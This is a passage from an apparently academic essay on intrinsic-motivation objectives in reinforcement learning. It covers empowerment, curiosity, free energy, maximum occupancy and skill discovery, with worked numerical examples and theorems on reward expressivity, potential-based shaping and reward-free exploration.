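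An agent that learns from camera images cannot list its possible outcomes at all. The common solution, which Belikov (2026) derives in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, is to train a second model *q* that takes the states before and after a step and estimates which action came between them. The reward for the step is

*r* = log *q*(*a* | *s*, *s*′) − log π(*a* | *s*)

where π is the policy. The agent earns most when it does something it might easily not have done and the result gives away what it did. If it chooses equally among its four moves in the open and *q* always identifies the move with certainty, it earns 0 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. If *q* gives the right move a probability of only one half, it earns 1 bit. On average an imperfect *q* can make the figure too low but never too high, so the expected reward is a lower bound on empowerment, and the bound tightens as *q* improves.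 Working backwards to the action is usually easier than predicting the outcome, because there are few actions and an enormous number of possible images.

However, this shortcut changes the agent's behaviour. The policy now does the probing, so the agent has to keep acting unpredictably to earn its reward, whereas the pendulum controller only had to simulate doing so. The one-step version can also miss influence that takes several actions. In an example from Belikov, the agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and then observes whether they differed. If it makes both at random, neither choice alone carries any information about the result, so the two one-step values add up to zero. Together, though, the choices determine the result and carry 1 bit of information about it.

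For physical systems, Tiomkin and colleagues assume that the imagined actions are small. Small pushes have roughly proportional effects even in a system whose large movements are complicated, so with one action and one sensed quantity,

outcome = *g* × action + noise

The gain *g* is how much the system magnifies a push by the time the agent senses the result. If the actions have a variance (their power) of at most *P* and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the best probing distribution is also Gaussian. The outcome then has variance *g*²*P* + σ², of which the noise accounts for σ², and the capacity is

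½ ln(1 + *g*²*P*/σ²)

in nats, each of which is about 1.44 bits.

Power and noise are the same everywhere in this model, so states with higher gain have higher empowerment. For the kicked one-metre pendulum, the gain was about 0.73 at the top and 0.32 at the bottom. If *P* equals σ², empowerment is 0.31 bits at the top and 0.07 bits at the bottom. With a hundred times the power, it is 2.9 bits at the top and 1.7 bits at the bottom. The top scores higher in both cases, and any other state where the dynamics magnify the agent's actions scores highly for the same reason.

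The noise cannot be zero, because a noiseless continuous sensor would register infinitely many decimal places, and almost any influence would count as infinite empowerment. Designers therefore add observation noise, as Tiomkin and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both do. The size of the noise they choose determines how small a difference counts as a different outcome.

With several motors and sensors, the problem splits into independent channels with different gains, and the agent has to divide its power among them. The rule for doing so is called water-filling. Each channel is like a hole with its floor at height σ²/*g*², so a higher gain makes a deeper hole, and the power is like water poured in. If two channels have floors at 0.25 and 1, half a unit of power goes entirely into the deeper one and fills it to 0.75. Two units fill both to a level of 1.625, with 1.375 units in the first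 and 0.625 in the second. An agent with little power therefore concentrates it on the direction in which its actions have the most effect.

This method takes far less computation than listing sequences. It still needs the dynamics, but only near the agent's current trajectory, and Tiomkin and colleagues suggest that neural networks could estimate them from data.

### Fixation on an easily controlled object

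An agent rewarded for empowerment goes where its actions can most affect what it senses, whether or not those effects are useful. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their grid and computed empowerment over five moves. It was 5.93 bits far from the box and rose to as much as 7.79 bits near a box the agent could push, because walks that ended in the same cell could leave the box in different places. Near an immovable box, empowerment fell slightly because the box blocked some moves. If the agent's sensors didn't detect the pushable box, the box had no effect on empowerment.

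It is impressive that the formula picks out the box worth having nearby, since it has no term for boxes. The same property can keep an agent in one spot indefinitely, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". A dial with 1,000 reliable settings gives an agent within reach of it almost 10 bits, slightly more than the four-move agent gets in the open from looking 30 moves ahead. The toy can even be another agent. If two agents answer each other's messages predictably, each can receive a reward equal to the logarithm of the size of their alphabet without exchanging anything useful.

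A thought experiment in Klyubin and colleagues' second paper also shows that empowerment doesn't depend on whether an ability is useful. If senses took resources to maintain and evolution selected for empowerment, animals in total darkness would lose their eyes. But an animal that could produce a flash visible to itself would keep both the flash and the eyes, even if they were useless.

Belikov doubts that a better objective would solve the problem and suggests changing the environment. If every action uses energy and a tired agent moves unreliably, its empowerment falls as it plays, and it has to leave the toy to find food. This is only a proposed experiment so far. It would also shift some of the design work from the reward to the environment, because somebody would have to decide how much energy turning the dial uses.

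### Curiosity and the noisy television

Empowerment gives an agent little reason to explore. Salge and colleagues note that an agent with plenty of control in its current state already scores well on empowerment, even if it knows almost nothing about its surroundings. Curiosity rewards are meant to provide that reason to explore.

The simplest one is prediction error. The agent learns a model *f* that predicts the next state, and its reward is the distance between the prediction and what happens:

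*r* = ‖*s*′ − *f*(*s*, *a*)‖

An agent rewarded for its model's prediction errors goes where the model is poor. As the model improves there, the reward falls toward zero and the agent moves on. In a building where nothing happens at random, this is a good way to see every room. A related reward, for novelty, falls each time the agent revisits a state.

Novelty and surprise rewards can both fail in front of a noisy television. Static is always new, and the next picture stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the reward continues. In Belikov's formulas, the surprise that remains once the model is as good as it can be is *H*(*S*′|*s*,*a*), which empowerment subtracts. An empowerment-seeking agent would therefore value the static only if it could control the pixels.

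One remedy is to reward learning progress, the amount by which the model's error falls after an update:

*r* = error before learning − error after learning

Another objective is to reward information gain, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before it. Suppose an agent watches someone toss a coin and has no idea how biased it is. The first toss gives it an expected 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the next toss gives only about 0.007 bits. Each toss still carries a full bit of surprise, so an agent rewarded for surprise would keep watching long after one rewarded for information gain had turned to something else.

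The protection depends on what the information is about. If the agent's model includes which face of a die is showing, every throw gives it log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, and as Belikov notes, this amount never declines. This helps to explain an apparent disagreement between Belikov, who presents information gain as a way to tell useful exploration from watching noise, and *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026), which names the noisy television as the characteristic paradox of information gain. The viewer in that paper does not know that the screen shows only noise and keeps looking for a hidden message. An agent will keep watching if its model cannot represent static as random, or if it counts each new picture as knowledge; otherwise it will lose interest.

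Learning progress has a similar weakness if the agent measures it on observations the model has just learned from. Suppose a model predicts the tosses of a fair coin, scored as 0 or 1. It starts at 0.5 and moves its prediction a fifth of the way towards each result. After a 1 it predicts 0.6, so its error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the agent receives a reward of 0.1, even though the model can predict the next toss no better than before. The agent can collect such rewards indefinitely. Testing the model on observations it has not just learned from avoids the problem, but requires setting some observations aside.

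The designer can also filter out noise before computing any reward, by training a network to infer the agent's action from successive states and then measuring surprise using only the features that the network relies on. These features should exclude static that has nothing to do with the agent's actions. The filter is less reliable if the agent holds the remote control, because the network then has to use the picture to infer whether the agent pressed a button.

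When an agent rewarded for learning progress or for information gained about its model has learned all it can, its reward is zero everywhere and it has no reason to prefer one action over another. These objectives therefore suit a preparatory phase before a task, but would be a poor basis for behaviour that has to continue.

### Surprise minimisation and the dark room

An agent can instead try to avoid surprise. Its reward for an observation *o* is log *P*(*o*), where *P* describes the observations it expects or prefers, such as a body temperature near 37 °C. In a turbulent world this can produce useful behaviour, because the agent has to counteract whatever pushes it away from its preferred states.

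The best-known theory of this kind is the free energy principle, whose advocates apply it to brains and to living things in general. Calculating *P*(*o*) exactly would mean adding up every hidden cause that could have produced the observation. The agent therefore minimises a quantity that is easier to compute, the free energy

*F* = −log *P*(*o*) + *D*[*Q*(*s*) ‖ *P*(*s*|*o*)]

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and *Q*(*s*) is the agent's current belief about the hidden state *s*. Because *D* is never negative, *F* is never less than the surprise. Improving the belief brings *F* down towards the surprise, and acting to get more expected observations brings the surprise itself down.

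To plan ahead, the agent compares courses of action by their expected free energy. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* breaks this down into two terms, which amount to

*G* = expected surprise − expected information gain

and the agent prefers the plan with the lowest *G*. The second term is a curiosity reward, so such an agent does not avoid everything new.

Whether the agent explores depends on how strong its preferences are. Suppose it is in a warm room, its preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to warmth and 0.1 to cold, and a closed door leads to a room that is equally likely to be warm or cold. The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected surprise minus expected information gain. Staying gives −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits of surprise and no information. Going through the door gives an expected 1.74 bits of surprise and 1 bit of information, for a net 0.74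 bits, so the agent stays. With milder preferences of 0.6 and 0.4, the net is 0.74 bits for staying and 0.03 for the door, so it goes through. Once it has seen the room, it has no more information to gain, and it returns if the room is cold.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a person who wants only to stay close to a comfortable bodily state has a dark room with water, food and shelter. Nothing outside could improve on it, so the person never leaves. Rewarding information gain delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it if the agent can learn everything about its world.

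The preferences also make it doubtful that the whole objective is intrinsic. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, which is sympathetic to the theory, concedes that in computer models the preferences work much like an ad hoc reward function. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, one version of the free-energy agent with an unlimited, discounted future is equivalent to an ordinary reward maximiser that earns 1 for each step it stays alive. If a designer chose the preferences for a particular task, *log P*(*o*) would be an engineered reward.

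### Maximum occupancy and the grand roulette

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' own proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards variety directly. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum

Σ γᵗ [α *H*(*A*|*s*ₜ) + β *H*(*S*′|*s*ₜ,*a*ₜ)]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable the results of those actions are. The weights α and β set how much each entropy contributes. In many of the experiments β is zero, so only the first entropy counts.

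Because the objective sums entropy over the future, the agent does not simply thrash about at random. A dead agent has only one "action", remaining dead, so its entropy is zero from then on. The agent therefore has to stay alive to keep acting in varied ways, and when it is short of energy it may go straight to the nearest food with no variety at all.

The agent's caution depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0, and the agent must choose a room and stay there. The first room is safe and allows two actions at each step. The second allows eight, but carries a 10% risk of death per step whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9, the safe room is worth 6.9 and the dangerous one 10.9, so the agent chooses the dangerous room. With γ = 0.99, the values are 69 and 19, and it chooses the safe one. The choice of γ therefore affects how much risk the agent accepts, even though nobody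 specified an acceptable level.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets a few reasonable conditions. The conditions are that rarer paths count for more, the measure is smooth, and the occupancy of a long path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts. The last condition is useful because an agent can compute a sum one step at a time with standard reinforcement learning methods. Mutual information does not add up this way, as Belikov's two choices show, which is one reason empowerment usually has a fixed horizon.

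Moreno-Bote and colleagues use the occupancy formula to relate the other objectives to one another. A negative β rewards predictable results and approximates empowerment. A large positive β, with states that represent the agent's beliefs, approximates information gain. Adding a term for preferred states yields something close to the free energy principle. However, the approximation to empowerment can be poor. An agent choosing among ten buttons that do nothing has zero empowerment, because every button has the same result. The occupancy formula still assigns this choice log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per step, even with a negative β.

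Moreno-Bote and colleagues call the corresponding trap the grand roulette, after a gambler who finds a wheel with a vast number of possible bets and never stops playing. The noisy television can also be a problem when β is positive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms, in one of which the agent moved at random regardless of the action it chose. A higher β drew the agent into the noisy room, while a higher γ kept it out because the agent could not reliably reach food without control over its movement.

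The formula could instead measure the entropy of actions relative to a default policy, as designers often do. If the default chooses evenly among the available actions, having more of them brings no benefit, so useless buttons lose their appeal. But an agent that acts at random then receives the same reward as a dead one, and with β at zero, there is no longer a reason to survive.

*Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* raises a deeper objection to the survival argument. Physically, a body that dies and decays goes to a state of higher entropy, so an agent that seeks entropy ought to seek death. The simulated agents avoid it only because the model separates an agent's actions from the rest of the world and gives dead agents no actions. The objection seems right, but it weakens the principle more as a theory of life than as a method for designing machines, since any robot's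 designer has to list its actions anyway.

### Skill discovery

The remaining objective aims at a repertoire of behaviours. At the start of each episode, the method DIAYN (short for "Diversity Is All You Need") draws a code *z* at random, say a number from 1 to 4, and the policy takes the code as an extra input. A classifier *q* then tries to infer the code from the states the agent visits, and the reward is

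*r* = log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*)

With four equally likely codes, the agent earns nothing if the classifier can only guess and log₂ 4 = 2 bits if the classifier is certain and right. To earn the 2 bits, the agent has to go to different states under different codes, and each code comes to stand for a skill. An additional term rewards varied actions within each skill, so that the skills differ in the states they reach and not only in the actions they use. The method resembles empowerment, with the code in place of the action sequence, and needs no model of the dynamics.

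An agent can maximise this reward with behaviours that differ only slightly. Belikov imagines an agent at the centre of a disc, which it divides into slices, one for each code. The classifier can identify the slice as soon as the agent moves slightly off centre, so the reward is already at its maximum and travelling to the edge would add nothing. A robot arm could get the maximum reward by waving in four distinguishable ways. Adding a reward for novelty would push the agent outwards, which suggests that combining objectives can help, although someone then has to decide how to weight them.

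DIAYN also discourages skills that reach the same result by different means. A robot can get a spoon into a mug by dropping the spoon in or by scooping it up with the mug, but both end in the same state, where the classifier cannot distinguish them. The objective does not train the agent to combine skills or choose when to use them, which it would need to do to reuse them in a task.

### The objectives side by side

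| Objective | What the agent needs to know | What it does once nothing is left to learn | Where it gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | How its actions affect what it senses, over a chosen horizon | Goes to the state with the most options nearby and stays close to it | At an easily controlled object with many settings |
| Prediction error | A prediction of the next state | Seeks out whatever remains random; in a fully predictable world, has no preference | At the noisy television |
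| Information gain and learning progress | How uncertain it is, or how fast its errors are falling | Has no preference, since every reward is zero | At noise that it cannot recognise as noise or that it counts as knowledge |
| Surprise minimisation, including expected free energy | Which observations it prefers and what hidden causes produce them | Settles where its observations match its preferences | In the dark room |
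| Maximum occupancy | Which actions each state allows, where they lead and which states are final | Keeps varying its behaviour, with breaks to find energy | At the grand roulette, or among buttons that do nothing |
| Skill discovery (DIAYN) | Which code is active, and how well a classifier can infer it from the state | Repeats the skills it already has | At small differences that are enough for the classifier |

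## What theorems say about objectives without a task

A theorem can settle a question for every environment that meets its assumptions. Several theorems bear on whether objectives without a task could replace task rewards. Most support the weak thesis, that such objectives prepare an agent for a task reward or help it learn from one.

### Goals that no reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. Silver and colleagues (2021) proposed a bolder hypothesis, "reward is enough", under which intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. Their hypothesis concerns what an agent would become by maximising reward, rather than what rewards can express.

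Neither hypothesis requires the reward to be engineered for a task. Research on intrinsic rewards even relies on Sutton's hypothesis. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues note in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* that researchers who build agents that set their own goals tend to assume that a reward function can define every goal.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. It assumes a finite environment, a fixed discount factor and policies without randomness. The simplest kind of task it considers divides all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal from the starting state and every other policy earns less. The paper proves that for some pairs of environment and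 task, no Markov reward can express the task.

Suppose an agent walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and the task is to press a different colour in each room. The agent can press red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then red and blue are both optimal choices in each room. The best choice in the second room cannot depend on what the agent pressed in the first, because neither the state nor the reward records it. Pressing red in both rooms is therefore also optimal, so the reward does not express the task.

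*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the exact set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it contains every policy that chooses from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state, with any probabilities, and no others. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies agree on the long-run value of each action, so the highest-value actions in each state form the lists. Therefore, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

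Adding memory solves the button problem, because if the state records which colour the agent pressed last, a reward for pressing the other one is easy to write. The theorem also does not hold for every finite environment, although *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates it that way. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any such task.

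Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in environments with a handful of states and actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Nobody would want most of these tasks done, so the result does not show how often designers face a task with no suitable reward. For a given environment, their algorithm finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, in polynomial time.

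Another of their results supports the complaint that engineered rewards are too specific. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who does not know where the agent will operate may be unable to write the right reward. But a Markov intrinsic reward could not express that task in all of the environments either.

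### The conditions a goal must meet

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can represent. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preference meets five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, the preference ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
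- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: placing the same experience *t* before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1.

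The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility *u* such that better distributions have higher expected utility. To get from a utility to a reward, Bowling and colleagues set the utility of the empty history to zero and define the reward *r*(*t*) as the utility of experiencing *t* alone. The fifth condition then gives

*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*)

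for every history *h*, and applying this repeatedly produces a discounted sum of rewards. Without the fifth condition a reward still exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

Some ordinary goals break these conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants as many fares as possible while keeping its average energy use at or below 10 units a day. It prefers plan A, with 10 fares and 10 units, to plan B, with 14 fares and 12 units, because B exceeds the limit. Then suppose a coin toss decides each day between the chosen plan and a quiet day with 2 fares and 8 units. The mixture with A averages 6 fares and 9 units, and the mixture with B averages 8 fares and 10 units. Both meet the limit, so the company now prefers B, which violates independence. A reward that subtracts a fixed penalty for each unit of energy cannot reproduce both choices, because a penalty above 2 fares per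 unit favours A in both cases and a smaller one favours B in both.

Attitudes to risk can violate the fifth condition. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. If the designer values the average total minus *k* times its variance, always choosing 1 is worth 1.5 − 0.25*k*. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, which is better when *k* exceeds 2. The agent can only follow that policy if it remembers the first number. As with the buttons, a state that records the past solves the problem.

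Whether completeness holds is more a philosophical question. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must rule out incomparable goals, as some philosophers think justice and mercy are. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adds a biological objection. It argues that an animal's drives set minimum standards to satisfy, because body temperature and blood sugar have lethal limits, and concludes that no scalar reward can represent such a goal. This conclusion seems too strong, because a reward of 1 for each step on which every variable is within its limits, and 0 forever after death, represents the goal of staying alive as long as possible. A scalar reward cannot, however, represent a threshold on a probability, such as keeping the risk of death below 1% and then eating as well as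 possible, for the same reason that it cannot represent the taxi company's limit.

These results give little support to the case against engineered rewards. They restrict the form of a reward regardless of its source, and empowerment calculated from the current state is Markov, just as a lap time is. Some intrinsic objectives escape the restriction. An objective that rewards the entropy of the agent's actions, as maximum occupancy does, depends on the policy as well as on what happens, so it can make playing rock, paper and scissors at random the only optimum. But a designer can add an entropy term to a task reward just as easily. The theorems also concern whether a suitable reward exists, whereas the boat in the lagoon and the car on the ramp went wrong because someone wrote an unsuitable one.

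### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

If a designer can express a goal as a reward, it seems natural to give the agent exactly that reward. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, later joined by Jonathan Sorg, argued that this can be a mistake. Their optimal reward problem separates the designer's goal *F* from the agent's reward *r* and asks for

*r*\* = argmax over *r* of E[*F*(what the agent does when it learns from *r*)]

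where the expectation covers all the environments the agent might face. The designer's goal is itself one of the candidate rewards, so the best candidate is never worse. If the agent always found the policy that maximises its reward, no other reward could do better than the goal. But real agents have limited memory, planning and time to learn, and a different reward can compensate for these limits.

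Suppose an agent in a corridor can plan only three steps ahead, and food appears alternately at the two ends, which are twenty steps apart. The designer wants the agent to eat as many meals as possible. If the agent is rewarded only for meals, all its plans look equally good until it is within three steps of the food, so it wanders. If it also gets a small reward for entering cells it has not visited recently, it walks from end to end and eats regularly. An agent that could plan twenty steps ahead would not need the extra reward.

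The best reward therefore depends on both the environments and the agent. Abel and colleagues recount that Sorg also distinguished between two roles of a reward, defining the task and providing the "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. A reward for meals defines the corridor task well but gives the agent almost no help in learning it.

Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to produce the second kind of reward from an agent's history in small grid worlds. They adjusted the network so that new agents learning from its output would collect as much task reward as possible over many episodes. The learned rewards encouraged agents to explore first and then exploit, and also helped agents that used a different learning algorithm from the one in training.

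This is a good argument for intrinsic rewards in limited agents, but it doesn't support the strong thesis. The best reward depends on the designer's goal, which somebody still has to specify. The agents in Zheng's experiment did without a task reward only because the network had already learned from one. The framework also doesn't identify in advance empowerment, curiosity or any other formula as the right reward. The benefit of intrinsic rewards should also shrink as agents get better at planning and learning.

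### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

A different reward can also lead the agent away from the goal, as the shaping rewards for self-driving cars showed. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number φ(*s*), its potential, and adds to the task reward for each step

*F* = γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)

where *s* is the state before the step and *s*′ the state after it. The agent gains when it moves to a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over *T* steps, the discounted total is

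[γφ(*s*₁) − φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γφ(*s*₂) − φ(*s*₁)] + … = γᵀφ(*s*_T) − φ(*s*₀)

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Such a sum is said to telescope. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term on the right vanishes over an unlimited future, and −φ(*s*₀) remains. Every policy starts in the same state, so shaping changes all their totals by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. In tasks that end, the designer has to give all final states the same potential, or the agent may prefer to finish in the one with the highest.

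If the rewards in CoastRunners had been based on a potential, with no discounting, the boat would have gained nothing by circling, because on each lap it would have lost as much on the way back as it earned on the way out. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without this form makes a worse policy score highest in some environment.

An intrinsic reward with this guarantee is safe to add to any task because it does not affect which policy is best. For the same reason, it cannot replace the task reward. If the designer removes the task reward and leaves only the shaping reward, every policy earns the same total.

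Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended the result to intrinsic rewards. Curiosity and novelty depend on what the agent has already experienced, so a potential based only on its current state cannot represent them. Lidayan and colleagues instead treat the agent's whole history *h* as part of the state. The value of being in state *s* with history *h* then splits into two parts,

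*V*(*s*, *h*) = [*V*(*s*, *h*) − *V*(*s*, *h*₀)] + *V*(*s*, *h*₀)

where *h*₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. The part in brackets is the value of the information gathered so far, and the last term is the value of being in that place given only the agent's initial beliefs. Finding that part of a maze is empty has information value because the agent can search elsewhere. Watching static on a television has none.

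A potential can now depend on the history, and the sum still telescopes. Lidayan and colleagues proved that this form is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best way of learning remains the best. They tested it on a gambling problem in which a player has ten pulls on a machine with two arms, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. When the potential was the number of pulls of whichever arm paid out first, training found the optimal strategy sooner. When the same number was a direct reward, training settled on a player that stuck too long with that arm, even when it was the bad one.

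They proved a more limited result for an ordinary agent learning one task. If the potential has an upper bound and never falls during training, the policy that maximises the shaped reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best policy for the task. The sum of shaping rewards within an episode telescopes, so the agent can influence only the potential at the end. Because the potential is bounded and never falls, it cannot keep rising by more than, say, 0.01, and the shaping reward the agent can still gain eventually becomes too small to change its behaviour. One such potential, for an agent facing 100 levers of which one pays out, is the number of different levers tried, which cannot exceed 100. Another is the highest accuracy the agent's predictions have ever reached on a fixed set of examples, which watching a noisy television cannot keep raising.

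The theorem guarantees which behavior the agent ends up with if learning succeeds, but not how fast it learns. Lidayan and colleagues demonstrated this in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to roll back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other to a flag. The agent loses a point for every step until the car reaches the flag. When the agent was also rewarded directly for distance from the bottom of the valley, it avoided the flag to keep collecting that reward. A potential based on the car's current distance stopped this but did not help the agent learn. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, helped it learn and kept the flag worth reaching.

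A test of a related method had mixed results. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) trained agents on five small grid games with three intrinsic rewards. They used each reward in its usual form and in a form that provably preserves the best policy, which they produced with a method Forbes had helped develop. On the hardest game, a large map with a locked door, only agents rewarded for reaching rarely visited states learned at all. They succeeded in four of ten runs with the usual form and six of ten with the policy-preserving form. In another game, the usual form of that reward succeeded in all ten runs, the policy-preserving form in seven, and agents with no intrinsic reward in eight. Ten runs are too few to rank the methods, but the failures show that an agent can fail to learn the best policy even when the reward provably preserves it.

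### Exploring before the task is known

Work on reward-free exploration provides the strongest theoretical support for preparing an agent without giving it a task. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration (2020)* motivates this approach by noting that designers often revise a handcrafted reward, and the agent may have to learn a new policy after each revision. It would be better to explore once and reuse the data.

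Jin and colleagues formalised this in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In the first phase the agent acts for a number of episodes, each *H* steps long, and sees states but no rewards. In the second phase someone reveals a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and the agent has to compute a policy within ε of the best without any further interaction. For an environment with *S* states and *A* actions, their algorithm needs on the order of

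*S*²*A*/ε²

episodes, multiplied by a polynomial in *H* and logarithmic factors. The same data then serve for any number of rewards.

The proof works because the agent is learning how the environment behaves, which does not depend on the reward. If its estimates are accurate wherever it could plausibly go, it can predict the value of any policy under any reward. It can ignore places it could hardly ever reach. For example, if an episode has 10 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, and no policy reaches a certain room more than once in a thousand episodes, the room can add at most 0.01 to the expected total reward.

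Reward-free exploration requires a number of episodes that grows with *S*², whereas learning with a single reward known in advance requires a number that grows with *S*. Jin and colleagues proved that the extra factor of *S* is unavoidable in the worst case. In an environment with 100 states, one reward-free phase could therefore take as many episodes as learning about 100 tasks separately, if other factors were equal. This rough worst-case comparison suggests that exploring without a task is worthwhile only when there will be many tasks or when nobody can say what they will be.

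The result also does not cover environments too large to visit thoroughly, such as those an agent sees through a camera. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) deals with some of these by assuming that a known list of features describes how the environment behaves. The number of episodes then depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. During exploration, the agent maximises only an intrinsic reward, equal to its uncertainty divided by *H*.

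But the guarantee holds for rewards that make the agent cover its environment, and many intrinsic rewards do not. An agent that seeks empowerment and stays with one toy would collect plenty of data about that toy but little about anything else. The second phase also needs a task reward, and the planner will optimise whatever reward it receives. If the reward in a boat race is for hitting targets, the planner will have the boat circle the lagoon hitting them instead of finishing the race.

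### The policies that skill learning misses

With skill discovery methods such as DIAYN, the agent prepares by storing distinguishable behaviours rather than data. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach et al., 2021) proves that, in general, these behaviours do not include the best policy for every reward, however many skills the agent learns.

A policy can be represented by its state distribution, meaning the share of time the agent spends in each state. The achievable distributions form a solid with flat faces and corners. A reward that depends only on the state defines a direction, and the furthest corner in that direction represents an optimal policy. Maximising mutual information also selects corners, but only those furthest from the average distribution of the selected skills, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can therefore miss a policy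 that is optimal for some reward because that policy's corner lies closer to the average.

An agent with three buttons shows how this happens. Each button sends it to one of three rooms, with these probabilities:

| Button | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Using buttons 1 and 2 equally often maximizes the mutual information between the skill and the room, at 0.67 bits. Each of those buttons' room distributions diverges from their average by 0.67 bits, while button 3's diverges by only 0.20 bits. Making button 3 a skill would lower the mutual information because an observer would often confuse it with the others. Yet if a designer later puts a reward of 1 in room C, button 3 earns 0.2 on average, while each learned skill earns 0.05.

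Combining skills does not necessarily fill the gap. In the example, any mixture of buttons 1 and 2 still reaches room C only 5% of the time. Abel and Ho give another case, in which a rat knows two good routes to a big piece of cheese. One route collects a small blue piece on the way, and the other collects a small pink piece. Averaging the routes could take the rat straight to the big piece without collecting either small one.

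Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that the average of the skills that maximise mutual information is the initial state distribution with the smallest worst-case loss when an opponent chooses the reward after the agent has finished preparing. The agent then moves to a new distribution, and its loss is the reward it still misses plus the divergence between the two distributions, which represents the difficulty of adapting. The proof relies on the fact that the input carrying the most information through a communication channel also produces the average output whose greatest divergence from any possible output is smallest. With the three buttons, no distribution is more than 0.67 bits from the average of the first two, while the greatest divergence from an equal mixture of all three is 0.69 bits.

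This is a reason to start from learned skills when nothing is known about the coming task. But designers usually know something about it, and a starting point chosen for likely tasks could do better on them. The theorem also assumes that the agent adapts perfectly and that divergence measures the effort of adapting. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out how the agent collects data and updates its policy, which account for most of that effort in practice.

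### Why random action can protect against disturbance

The clearest theorem for the claim about robustness concerns maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a common method that adds the entropy of the agent's actions to a task reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this method maximises a lower bound on how well the agent does when an adversary can alter the reward or the dynamics within certain limits.

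A single choice among *n* actions is enough to see why. Let π(*a*) be the probability of each action and *r*(*a*) its reward. An adversary may replace *r* with any other reward *r*′ for which the average of exp(*r*(*a*) − *r*′(*a*)) over the actions is at most 1. It can therefore cut the reward for one action only by a limited amount, and only if it raises the reward for others. With natural logarithms, the least the agent can then expect is

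Σ π(*a*)*r*(*a*) + *H*(π) − ln *n*

The last term is a constant, so the agent gets the best guarantee by maximising reward plus entropy.

Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0. An agent that always takes the first one earns 1 if nobody interferes, but the adversary can cut this to 0.31. The policy with the best guarantee takes the first action 73% of the time. It earns 0.73 without interference, but because it is less predictable, the adversary cannot bring its reward below 0.62.

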